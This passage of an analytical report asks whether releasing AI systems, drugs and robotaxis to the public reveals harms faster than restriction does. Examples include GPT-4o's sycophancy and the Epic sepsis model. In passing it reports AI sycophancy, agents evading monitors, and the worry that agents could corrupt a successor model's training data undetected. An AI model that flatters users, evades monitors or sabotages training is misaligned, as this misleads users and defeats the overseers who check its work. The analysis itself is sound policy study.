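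Anthropic itself has adopted 14 days as an experiment. The commitment, as quoted by Häggström (2026), who attacks it in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities. Staff could therefore use a new model for safety research from the first day. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), the company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its safeguards. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.

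Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate the delay with a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, the group to which Lifland belongs. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. Each new generation of AI has to wait, so the total delay is longer than one waiting period. The waits don't add up in full (to 360 days for six generations, for example) because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

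Lifland reaches similar figures for earlier milestones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Anthropic's six-week delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these estimates come from one family of models with wide uncertainty. Amodei wrote in his September essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and the estimated delays are far shorter than that.

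The waiting rule alone also doesn't require anyone to learn anything. A company could comply by leaving the new model idle for 60 days. On 2 December 2026, Patel proposed an amendment that would make use of the waiting time by barring companies from using a model to build its successor until the model had been in public use for at least 90 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could not have used Mythos for its own AI research unless Fable was also available to the public. Brinton had argued for a similar rule eight days earlier.

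This reverses premise 4. The rule would restrict the company's own research and make public use, which restrictions normally reduce, the condition for lifting the restriction. Patel expects such a rule to help researchers improve alignment by trial and error, alert the public and governments to what the models can do, and reduce both the race between companies and the concentration of power in the leading one.

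Patel's main argument for the amendment is that if a company cannot trust its monitors to catch a model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, it cannot trust them to catch a group of agents corrupting the next model's training data. The second failure would be worse, because the next model will have all the abilities of the current one and more. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) restates the point as a rule to take the smaller risk before the larger one.

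Misuse is the obvious objection. Patel treats the problems of safe public release as a subset of the problems of safe AI research, but they only partly overlap. A company's researchers are few, known to their employer and unlikely to want a bioweapon. The public includes some people who do want one and will try prompt after prompt until a safeguard fails. A model that follows instructions faithfully could be safe with the researchers and dangerous with those users. Patel's comparison therefore holds for models that pursue aims of their own, which are dangerous in either setting, but not for models that are dangerous because of what their users want.

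Patel accepts that companies should take the time to build safeguards against such users, and that a model need not go on sale as soon as training ends. At present a company can use a model internally at once and spend months preparing a public version. But under Patel's amendment the 90 days begin only at release, so each week spent on extra safeguards would also delay research on the successor. Patel sees the slower research as a benefit to humanity, but a company that fears losing the race might cut the safeguards to avoid the delay. A lawmaker who adopted the amendment would probably also have to require tests before release.

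It is also unclear how much 90 days without incident would prove. If ten million people used a model and nobody observed a particular harm, the rule of three would put its rate below about 3 in 10 million, but only for similar uses, and only if someone would have noticed a case. Patel suggests that the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals could not use it for that purpose during the wait. The public would then never test the model on the one activity the waiting period is meant to control. Some lessons would still carry over, such as those from ordinary coding tasks in which an agent tries to evade its monitor. AdamYedidia supports the amendment but is not convinced that a public period without incident would be strong evidence that a model is safe to use for building its successor.

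AdamYedidia and Häggström would still prefer to stop the development of frontier models altogether. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Amodei is offering to slow down slightly when the driver needs to stop. Both critics see the amendment as at best a better way to develop frontier models, which they think nobody should be doing.

### Use in other countries

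Premise 4 is often false when only one country bans a system, because its officials can study the results in countries that allow it. American officials learned about thalidomide this way, from births in Europe. The same can happen with AI. Italy's data protection authority kept ChatGPT out of the country for about four weeks in spring 2023 over privacy concerns, but people elsewhere went on using it, and what they found out was available in Italy too.

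This premise is closer to the truth when the restriction applies where the developer is based. The GPT-5.6 preview limited access everywhere, because OpenAI ran the model and decided who could use it. That left no foreign users to learn from, except users of similar models from other companies.

Foreign evidence also has to apply to local conditions. Safeguards may work better in English than in Italian, and a chatbot that gives bad medical advice does more damage where people have no doctor to correct it. A country that relies on foreign evidence also needs other countries to collect it. If users there have no way to report harm, a lack of reports is little evidence of safety.

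The harms of early deployment fall on people in the country that deploys first. They also get the benefits first, and may think the exchange worthwhile, but they rarely have a say in being the test case for other countries. Each government therefore has a reason to let another go first. If all of them wait, the evidence never arrives, and each will have assumed that its own caution had no downside. Waiting also doesn't protect a country from every harm, since an attacker abroad can use a model against a hospital in a country that has banned it.

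### Whether evidence changes decisions

Developers sometimes act on what they learn. According to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models went against their developers' intentions. Reinforcement learning is a part of training in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. OpenAI has also adopted safety requirements that could delay releases, a spokesperson told Mills. These are examples of premise 5. But since unreleased models caused some of the incidents, the examples also weaken the claim that developers need a public release before they will learn and respond.

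Evidence is less useful when people can't agree on what it shows. Cotra points out that companies seldom make claims about risk in a standard form that outsiders could confirm or refute. They publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests. A regulator who receives such scores has little basis for either lifting or imposing a restriction. Cotra wants the evidence itself to be open, because people cannot develop safety standards from judgements they cannot inspect.

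Commercial pressure can also make companies less likely to act on evidence. Some employees told Mills that they feared executives would put profit before safety. If executives did, a wide release might produce excellent evidence of harm and change nothing. The same is true of testing during a delay, because a company that would ignore its customers' reports may well ignore its own testers' findings.

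### Who has to prove what

While the evidence is incomplete, the result of the argument depends on who must supply it. Thierer places the burden on those who want to restrict AI, while Hawaii's 2024 bill would have placed it on the developer. Thierer's default can trap a regulator much as the strong precautionary principle can trap a developer. If the government may act only on proof of harm, and that proof comes only from use, it cannot restrict a system until the harm has occurred.

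Much of this dispute is now framed as a debate about evidence-based policy. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, published in Science, Rishi Bommasani, Sanjeev Arora, Jennifer Chayes and colleagues (2025) argue that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They want governments to encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after deployment and protect independent researchers who examine models, most of which can be done without restricting deployment.

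Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a government that sets the standard of evidence too high will systematically neglect some risks, because researchers can document measurable, familiar harms more easily than diffuse or new ones. Companies also control much of the information and can choose what to disclose. The paper describes how the tobacco industry around 1965 and the fossil fuel industry around 1985 called for more evidence to delay regulation.

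Wide use of tobacco supplied evidence of its harm but did not settle the matter, so premise 5 failed for years. Many millions of people smoked for decades, yet the industry went on disputing the findings long after researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer.

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Casper and colleagues also value evidence, and set out 15 regulatory goals that would help people identify and study AI risks, such as reporting incidents, registering models and protecting whistleblowers. The papers differ mainly on what a government may do before the evidence arrives. Casper and colleagues would not accept a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing.

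The *International AI Safety Report* describes an evidence dilemma in which a government that acts early also takes a risk, because its measures may prove unnecessary or ineffective. The first edition, from January 2025, described two ways to ease the dilemma. One is to agree in advance on protective measures that take effect when evidence of a risk appears, and the other is to require developers to show evidence of safety before they release a model. The first depends on somebody detecting the danger in time, and the second works only if testing before release can supply the required evidence.

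## What AI systems in public use have revealed

The argument against restriction depends on use having revealed harms that testing could not have found. Chatbots, a hospital warning system and self-driving cars have been in use long enough to check whether such harms are common. In most of these cases, somebody had predicted the problem or could have tested for it. How quickly the problem was discovered in use depended less on the number of users than on whether anyone could recognise a failure when it happened.

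### The misuse of GPT-3

In June 2020 OpenAI began giving selected developers and researchers access to GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. The company was particularly worried about influence operations, in which a government or other group spreads misleading political text. Outsiders had related fears, and *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020) examined how extremists might use the model.

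OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that after 21 months, the company had stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, and that their purposes went far beyond disinformation. Some were sending spam for dubious medical products, and others were acting out racist fantasies with the model. OpenAI had designed its rules and monitoring around political content and malicious code, and had to adapt them. It had also capped the length of the model's texts, because earlier influence campaigns relied on people writing long misleading articles. A pilot study found that the cap had little effect on how often customers broke the rules.

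This is fair evidence that developers learn from public use, since OpenAI could not have found out in a laboratory what strangers would want from the model. But a tester could quickly have made GPT-3 write a racist fantasy. OpenAI says it anticipated some of these misuses but not how prevalent they would be, so for those, public use revealed only how common they were.

OpenAI could count only the misuse it detected, and propagandists take more care to hide than people selling dubious medical products. In May 2024 it reported five covert influence operations that had used its models, so the original fear of such operations seems to have been early rather than mistaken.

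OpenAI learned most of this while it was still restricting access. Developers had to join a waiting list, and the company reviewed their applications and limited how much text they could generate. It dropped the waiting list only shortly before it published these lessons. Blocking an account was easy but did not help anyone who had already bought the pills. OpenAI gave no estimate of the harm.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

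On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had about 500 million users a week. By Sunday the 27th the company could see that the new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

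OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update scored well on mathematics, coding and chat, and that a small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe a larger role for the testers. They interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times, three of whom said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. OpenAI maintains that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. By both accounts, people inside the company noticed something wrong before the release.

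A better test was also available. In 2021, a researcher had described the danger of models that pursue human approval, and in 2022 Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy. The episode therefore only weakly supports the premise that testing before release cannot find important harms.

The small trial also produced evidence from real use, but that evidence was misleading, and a larger trial would not have helped. Users preferred the flattering answers and came back more often. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, which probably made the flattery worse, and then judged the result partly by whether users liked it.

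After the full release, users began to complain and compare replies in public. One jokingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and ChatGPT said it had potential. That kind of failure is obvious to any reader, and OpenAI acted within three days.

In the reversal, OpenAI went back only to a version from late March, which Altman also described as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

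### Users in distress

Harm to vulnerable users took much longer to recognise. In March 2025, before the April update, Altman and other executives received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but were not searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

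Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide that same month, and died in April. His parents sued OpenAI in August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how common such conversations were. The table applies its percentages to the 800 million people who then used ChatGPT each week.

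| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong in more than one row. The estimates are also fragile, because a small error rate matters a lot when a condition is rare. If OpenAI's detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those mistakes would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 percentage points in the first row.

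The figures count all users who appear to be in distress, which can include people who were ill before they used a chatbot. *The Parallel Consultation* (2026), a review of how patients use chatbots, concludes that existing reports of "AI-associated psychosis" cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen it. More than three years after ChatGPT's launch, there was still no suitable comparison group, so nobody could say how many people it had made ill.

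People had foreseen the danger, though. In 2020 Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, learned that vulnerable people were confiding in Replika, a companion app that ran on the company's technology. When Krueger asked the underlying model about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Krueger told the New York Times that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." The psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots could worsen delusions in people prone to psychosis.

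In a modest study in autumn 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it showed OpenAI which users to look at more closely.

Experience with real users improved the tests. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests before release. In a test on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations, the August 2025 version of GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 27% of cases, and the October version in 92%. OpenAI wrote the rules for this test and trained the model to follow them, so the gain may look larger than it is. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the October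 version than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject.

Lawsuits may eventually produce more evidence, because they can force a company to hand over internal records that researchers could not otherwise obtain. Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, reports that Iowa, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued under consumer protection laws in October 2026, almost 18 months after the April update. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others. OpenAI replies that it has already built protections for children and continues to improve them.

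### A sepsis alarm that nobody checked

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health record software, released a model that estimates each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of a model that predicts sepsis as the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Guessing would give a value of 0.5, and a perfect model would give 1. Epic reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 from studies at three sites.

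*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. The model's accuracy was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, even though it raised alarms for 18% of all patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pooled three outside studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an accuracy of 0.65.

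Epic and the researchers who tested its sepsis model had measured different things. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says Epic's analysis was not wrong but identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which are imprecise. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could score well by relying on their judgment.

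Three years of use in hundreds of hospitals had not exposed any of this. Doctors look for sepsis with or without the model, so when it missed a case, staff just saw another patient with sepsis, and a false alarm looked like caution. Someone had to compare thousands of the model's scores with patients' outcomes to discover that it was weak, and hospitals commonly install such tools without making that comparison.

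Hospitals can check a model's accuracy without relying on it, because software can calculate scores in the background without showing them to staff. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) used background scores from the original model to compare it with its successor. If hospitals had been required to run the 2018 model silently for a few months first, they would have started using it later but learned of its weakness years earlier. This restriction would have sped up learning about the model's accuracy, although a silent trial cannot show how doctors respond to alarms.

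Epic released the successor to its sepsis model in 2022. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, its accuracy ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. Most alarms were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

Even good evidence took a long time to change practice. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original model. The number of resulting deaths is unknown, and the 2026 study was not designed to measure deaths.

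### How many miles would prove a car safe

Self-driving cars are easier to study because exposure can be measured in miles and crashes are hard to miss. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles driven in the United States. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that their rates were lower.

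| What the test drives should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first row is the rule of three again: 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. For the last row the formula is

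n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (λ₀ − λ₁)]²

λ₀ is the death rate per mile for human drivers, and λ₁ is the car's, which is 20% lower. The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the car is better than a human driver, and the 0.842 again to 80% power. With λ₀ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and λ₁ = 0.872 × 10⁻⁸, the required distance is 11.3 billion miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need more than 500 years to cover it.

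Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot show before release that self-driving cars cause fewer deaths. They recommend simulations, pilot studies, and regulations that adapt as evidence comes in. But the table also shows how much the strength of the evidence depends on which harm is measured. A commercial fleet can drive 161 million miles, so it can provide good evidence about injuries long before it can provide any about deaths.

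### The cost of waiting for a better car

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and David Groves used 500 scenarios to compare releasing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Waiting never saved more lives in the long run.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios. In one, the cars go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, and account for 80% of all miles after 40 years. By 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and the cars account for 80% of miles after 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved only 580,000 lives.

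*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model in which the user chooses how safe the cars are at first and how quickly they improve. The model therefore does not show that deployment makes cars safer, and supporters of early deployment can easily read too much into the difference of 520,000 lives.

Lost learning also seems to account for only a small part of the difference. Cars in wide use become nearly perfect in 2035, and cars held back do so by 2040, so the assumed benefit of learning from use is about five years. Most of the extra deaths occur because people who could have been riding in safer cars still drive themselves, which is a serious harm of restriction but not a loss of learning.

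The early policy has a practical problem as well. By the formula above, showing that cars are 10% safer in terms of deaths would take about 51 billion miles. A regulator who wanted to release cars at exactly that point could not tell when they had reached it, and might approve a car that was worse than a human driver. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to measure this. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after one crash could stop the whole industry, and thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Kalra's spouse ran a self-driving start-up at the time. RAND states that this had no influence on the research.)

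### Waymo and Cruise on the road

Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has since driven enough to test some of this. By its own figures, in 96 million miles without a driver up to June 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 80% fewer with any injury, than human drivers would have had in the same places.

At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have injured about 74 people over that distance and killed only about one. Chance cannot explain an 80% reduction in injuries from that level, so the evidence on injuries is strong while the evidence on deaths is still thin, much as Kalra and Paddock's table predicts.

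The comparison depends on the crash rate used for human drivers. *Benchmarks for Retrospective Automated Driving System Crash Rate Analysis* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Waymo employees, bases this rate on crashes reported to the police. People do not report every crash, and Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that about a quarter of injuries go unreported. Robotaxi companies, however, must report even minor collisions to the federal government. Without a correction, this difference makes robotaxis look worse than they are, though it matters less for serious injuries, which rarely go unreported.

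A good average safety record can hide repeated failures in a particular situation. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop sign to let children cross. In autumn 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Waymo changed its software in November, but the district recorded at least five more violations later that month. In December the company formally recalled the software in about 3,000 cars, but more violations followed in January.

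Nobody was hurt, so crash statistics would not have revealed that the software was failing to stop for school buses. The district found the problem because its buses carry cameras to catch drivers who don't stop. A stopped school bus is an obvious thing to test, but real streets probably added details, such as the angle of a bus or a blocked view of its lights, that made the software misjudge it. The repeated violations also show that finding a fault quickly does not guarantee a quick repair.

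Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had a failure that would have been much harder for testers to foresee. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, as it was designed to do after a collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. This single case was enough to reveal the fault.

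Cruise knew about the dragging by the next morning. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging only later, from another agency. On 24 October the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and halted its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 it admitted to submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

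This was the kind of backlash Kalra had warned about, although Cruise's conduct after the crash made it much worse. Less than two months before the crash, Cruise had won permission to charge for rides at all hours across San Francisco. Its rapid expansion ended with none of its cars carrying passengers, so it produced no further evidence from use. Waymo kept operating in the city.

### Which harms came to light quickly

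The time it took to discover each problem varied from a day to several years.

| Problem | Who brought it to light | Time from the start of use or the event |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi dragging a pedestrian | Cruise, then regulators | A day for Cruise, longer for California |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | Users | Two to three days |
| Robotaxis passing school buses | A school district with cameras | Within months of the school year starting |
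| Unexpected uses of GPT-3 | OpenAI's monitoring | Within 21 months |
| Weak sepsis predictions | University researchers | About three years |
| Mental distress among ChatGPT users | Users, families and reporters | Nearly three years to a published estimate; causal effect still unknown |

Public use revealed problems fastest when one incident was enough to recognise them and the person who saw it had a reason to speak up, as with a flattering reply or a car passing a school bus. Misuse of GPT-3 took longer to find because people who abuse a model don't report themselves, so OpenAI had to look for them. The first signs of mental distress were strange emails and individual tragedies, from which OpenAI could not tell how many people were affected or whether ChatGPT was the cause. The sepsis model's weakness produced no recognisable incident, and researchers found it only by comparing the model's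 scores with patients' records.

The table is also limited to known cases. It would omit a harm like the sepsis model's in a product that no researcher has examined, however many people used that product.

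## Medicines: rare harms, slow approvals and follow-up after sale

Hinton has proposed approving AI systems the way the FDA approves medicines. Since 1938, American law has required companies to show the FDA that a new drug is safe before they sell it, and since 1962 they have also had to show that it works. Under these restrictions, some drugs have still caused harms that trials missed, and patients have gone without treatments while regulators waited.

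A company starts with laboratory and animal tests, and must submit the results to the FDA before it gives the drug to anyone. Three phases of trials in people follow. The typical figures in the table come from the FDA's *Step 3*, except the length of the review, which comes from MSD Manuals' *From Laboratory to Medicine Cabinet*.

| Stage | People who take the drug | Usual length | Main purpose |
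|---|---|---|---|
| Animal tests | None | Varies | Detect poisonous effects |
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose |
| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred | Months to two years | Look for benefits and side effects |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 | One to four years | Show whether the drug works |
| FDA review | Nobody new | Six months to a year | Weigh all the evidence |
| Phase 4, after sale | Several thousand in studies, plus ordinary patients | Open-ended | Find rare and slow harms |

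About 70% of drugs move on from phase 1, 33% from phase 2 and 25% to 30% from phase 3. Most candidates therefore fail after a few hundred or a few thousand people have taken them, and the wider public is never exposed to their faults.

This restriction postpones some evidence, but it also helps produce evidence. A company cannot earn anything from the drug until it has run the trials, so it pays for them. Patients who want the drug usually have to join a trial, and most large trials randomly assign them to the drug or a comparison treatment. This gives researchers a fair comparison, which they still lack for ChatGPT and mental illness.

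Drug approval trials are too small and short to detect every harm. Most trials that decide approval enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge's *Postmarket safety events common in FDA-approved drugs*. By the rule of three, if a harm doesn't occur in a trial of 1,000 people, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 330.

### Thalidomide

The German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957. Doctors also gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness, and companies distributed it in 46 countries. It caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children, according to *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015). Many were born with hands or feet attached almost directly to the trunk. *Long-term follow-up of thalidomide embryopathy* notes that routine tests on rodents had found the drug non-toxic.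 Mice later proved less sensitive to it than rabbits and monkeys.

The American company Merrell applied to the FDA in September 1960 to sell thalidomide. Approval was automatic unless the FDA objected within 60 days. WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) reports that Merrell expected approval to be a formality because the drug was already widely used elsewhere. West Germans were taking a million doses a day, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found Merrell's evidence poor and kept asking for more. She worried about reports of nerve damage and possible effects in pregnancy, but did not know that the drug caused malformations. This was a precautionary restriction in the strong form, since Merrell had to show that the drug was safe and had not done so.

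The proof that thalidomide was harmful came from countries that had allowed it. In 1961 Widukind Lenz in Germany and William McBride in Australia independently linked the drug to the malformations. Grünenthal withdrew it in Germany that November, and Merrell told Kelsey about the withdrawal on the 30th. The United States therefore learned of the danger without thousands of American children being injured.

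However, Americans were neither fully protected nor promptly informed. Seidman's 1977 article *The Politics of Policy Analysis* reports that Merrell had distributed more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to 1,200 doctors as an experimental drug, which the law allowed with almost no supervision. About 20,000 patients took them, including 624 whom doctors reported as pregnant. After the drug's withdrawal in Germany, Merrell warned only 37 American doctors, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* Most of the public heard nothing until the Washington Post put the story on its front page in July 1962, almost eight months after the withdrawal. Seidman counts ten malformed babies whose mothers had taken American-supplied tablets early in pregnancy. Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* estimates 17, including those whose mothers obtained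 the drug overseas.

Approval of thalidomide in the United States might have brought the discovery forward a little, since more births would have given doctors more cases to notice. But Germany already had plenty of cases, and doctors had been slow to connect them with the drug. Helen Taussig, an American cardiologist who investigated there in early 1962, knew of an affected baby born by 1959 and estimated that there were as many as 6,000. She also learned that American army hospitals did not use thalidomide and that servicemen's children appeared to be unaffected. Comparison with these families, who had gone without the drug, helped to show that it was the cause.

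### The price of the 1962 amendments

The thalidomide scandal helped Congress pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in October 1962, although existing law had already kept the drug off the American market. The amendments are best known for requiring proof that a drug works, but that requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. The more relevant provisions gave the FDA control over trials in people and removed the deadline after which approval was automatic.

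The amendments greatly increased the evidence that companies had to collect. Before 1962, much of it amounted to testimonials from doctors. Seidman reports that the drug company Parke-Davis submitted 73 pages for a cough medicine in 1948 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what this cost patients. The number of drugs with a new chemical formula fell from an average of 41.5 a year in 1951–62 to 16.1 in 1963–70. To estimate how many would have appeared without the amendments, Peltzman assumed that companies want a certain number of drugs on the market, and that this number rises with sales of medicines and doctors' services. Each year they close part of the gap between the number they want and the number they have:

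new drugs this year = k × (drugs wanted this year − drugs available at the end of last year)

In the data for 1948–62, k was about 0.67, so companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year. Extended past 1962, the equation predicts about 41 new drugs a year. Companies introduced about 25 fewer a year, and Peltzman attributed the whole shortfall to the amendments.

Patients would have lost little if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman tested whether they were by looking at how demand for new drugs changed as buyers gained experience with them. If advertising had misled doctors before 1962, they should have discovered this within a few years, and demand should have dropped. Overall, demand hardly dropped, but 16 drugs whose value medical experts questioned lost an average of 13% of their market share each year. Peltzman concluded that buyers were already abandoning poor drugs, and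 that the amendments had kept out good and bad drugs alike.

By this estimate, the missing drugs cost patients $300 million to $400 million a year, and weaker price competition cost them another $50 million. On pessimistic assumptions, the amendments saved $100 million to $150 million of spending on ineffective drugs, but less than half that after allowing for buyers' learning. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on drug purchases.

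These findings support the idea that people can learn which products work by using them. They provide much less evidence about harm, which the 1973 paper leaves out. A patient can tell whether a sleeping pill brings sleep, but not whether it slightly raises the risk of a heart attack. In a separate study of safety, Peltzman weighed an occasional disaster like thalidomide against delays to major treatments, and suggested that people would probably be better off accepting more such disasters in return for faster progress. Seidman calls that analysis highly speculative, because nobody knew how many disasters or cures the law had prevented.

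The FDA and its allies attacked the 1973 estimate at Senate hearings that year. They pointed out that the decline had begun before the amendments, since new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. Peltzman's equation reproduces that fall, but he fitted it to only 15 years of data. The FDA also argued that the number of important new drugs had stayed fairly stable for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's choice of important drugs was subjective, and that an unpublished version of its list showed a significant change.

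Senator Gaylord Nelson objected more fundamentally that Peltzman measured a drug's value by how much of it people bought, although doctors choose the drugs without paying for them and sometimes choose badly. If sales are a poor guide to medical value, Peltzman's dollar estimate is unreliable even if the amendments did reduce the number of new drugs.

Another difficulty is that thalidomide probably made companies and doctors more cautious whatever the law required. Peltzman partly addresses this by comparing the United States with Britain, which had many thalidomide victims. The United States introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71. That relative fall of just over half suggests that American rules reduced the supply of new drugs.

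### The drug lag

Critics called the later arrival of new medicines in the United States the "drug lag". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reports that development times rose from a couple of years in the early 1960s to most of a decade by 1976. William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States between 1962 and 1971 and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the extra caution. He wanted the FDA to keep regulating drugs but release them earlier and monitor them better after sale.

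This criticism had more effect on the FDA than Peltzman's. The agency had approved no new heart or circulation drugs between 1968 and 1972, partly because one sceptical official could block them. Its managers recognised the problem and sped up the process, and in 1974 Wardell acknowledged a marked improvement.

At the hearings, Peltzman had named practolol, a British heart drug, as one that Americans were missing. In 1975 its maker withdrew it from general use after British doctors linked it to severe eye damage and scarring in the abdomen. Once again, Americans learned about a drug's harm from its effects on patients abroad. But the lag also delayed access to useful drugs in the same group, the beta-blockers, some of which prevent deaths after heart attacks.

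The harm from delaying a drug is easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients it would have saved. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, could find no congressional hearing into a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count. Officials therefore heard far more about the dangers of approving drugs too soon than about the dangers of delay.

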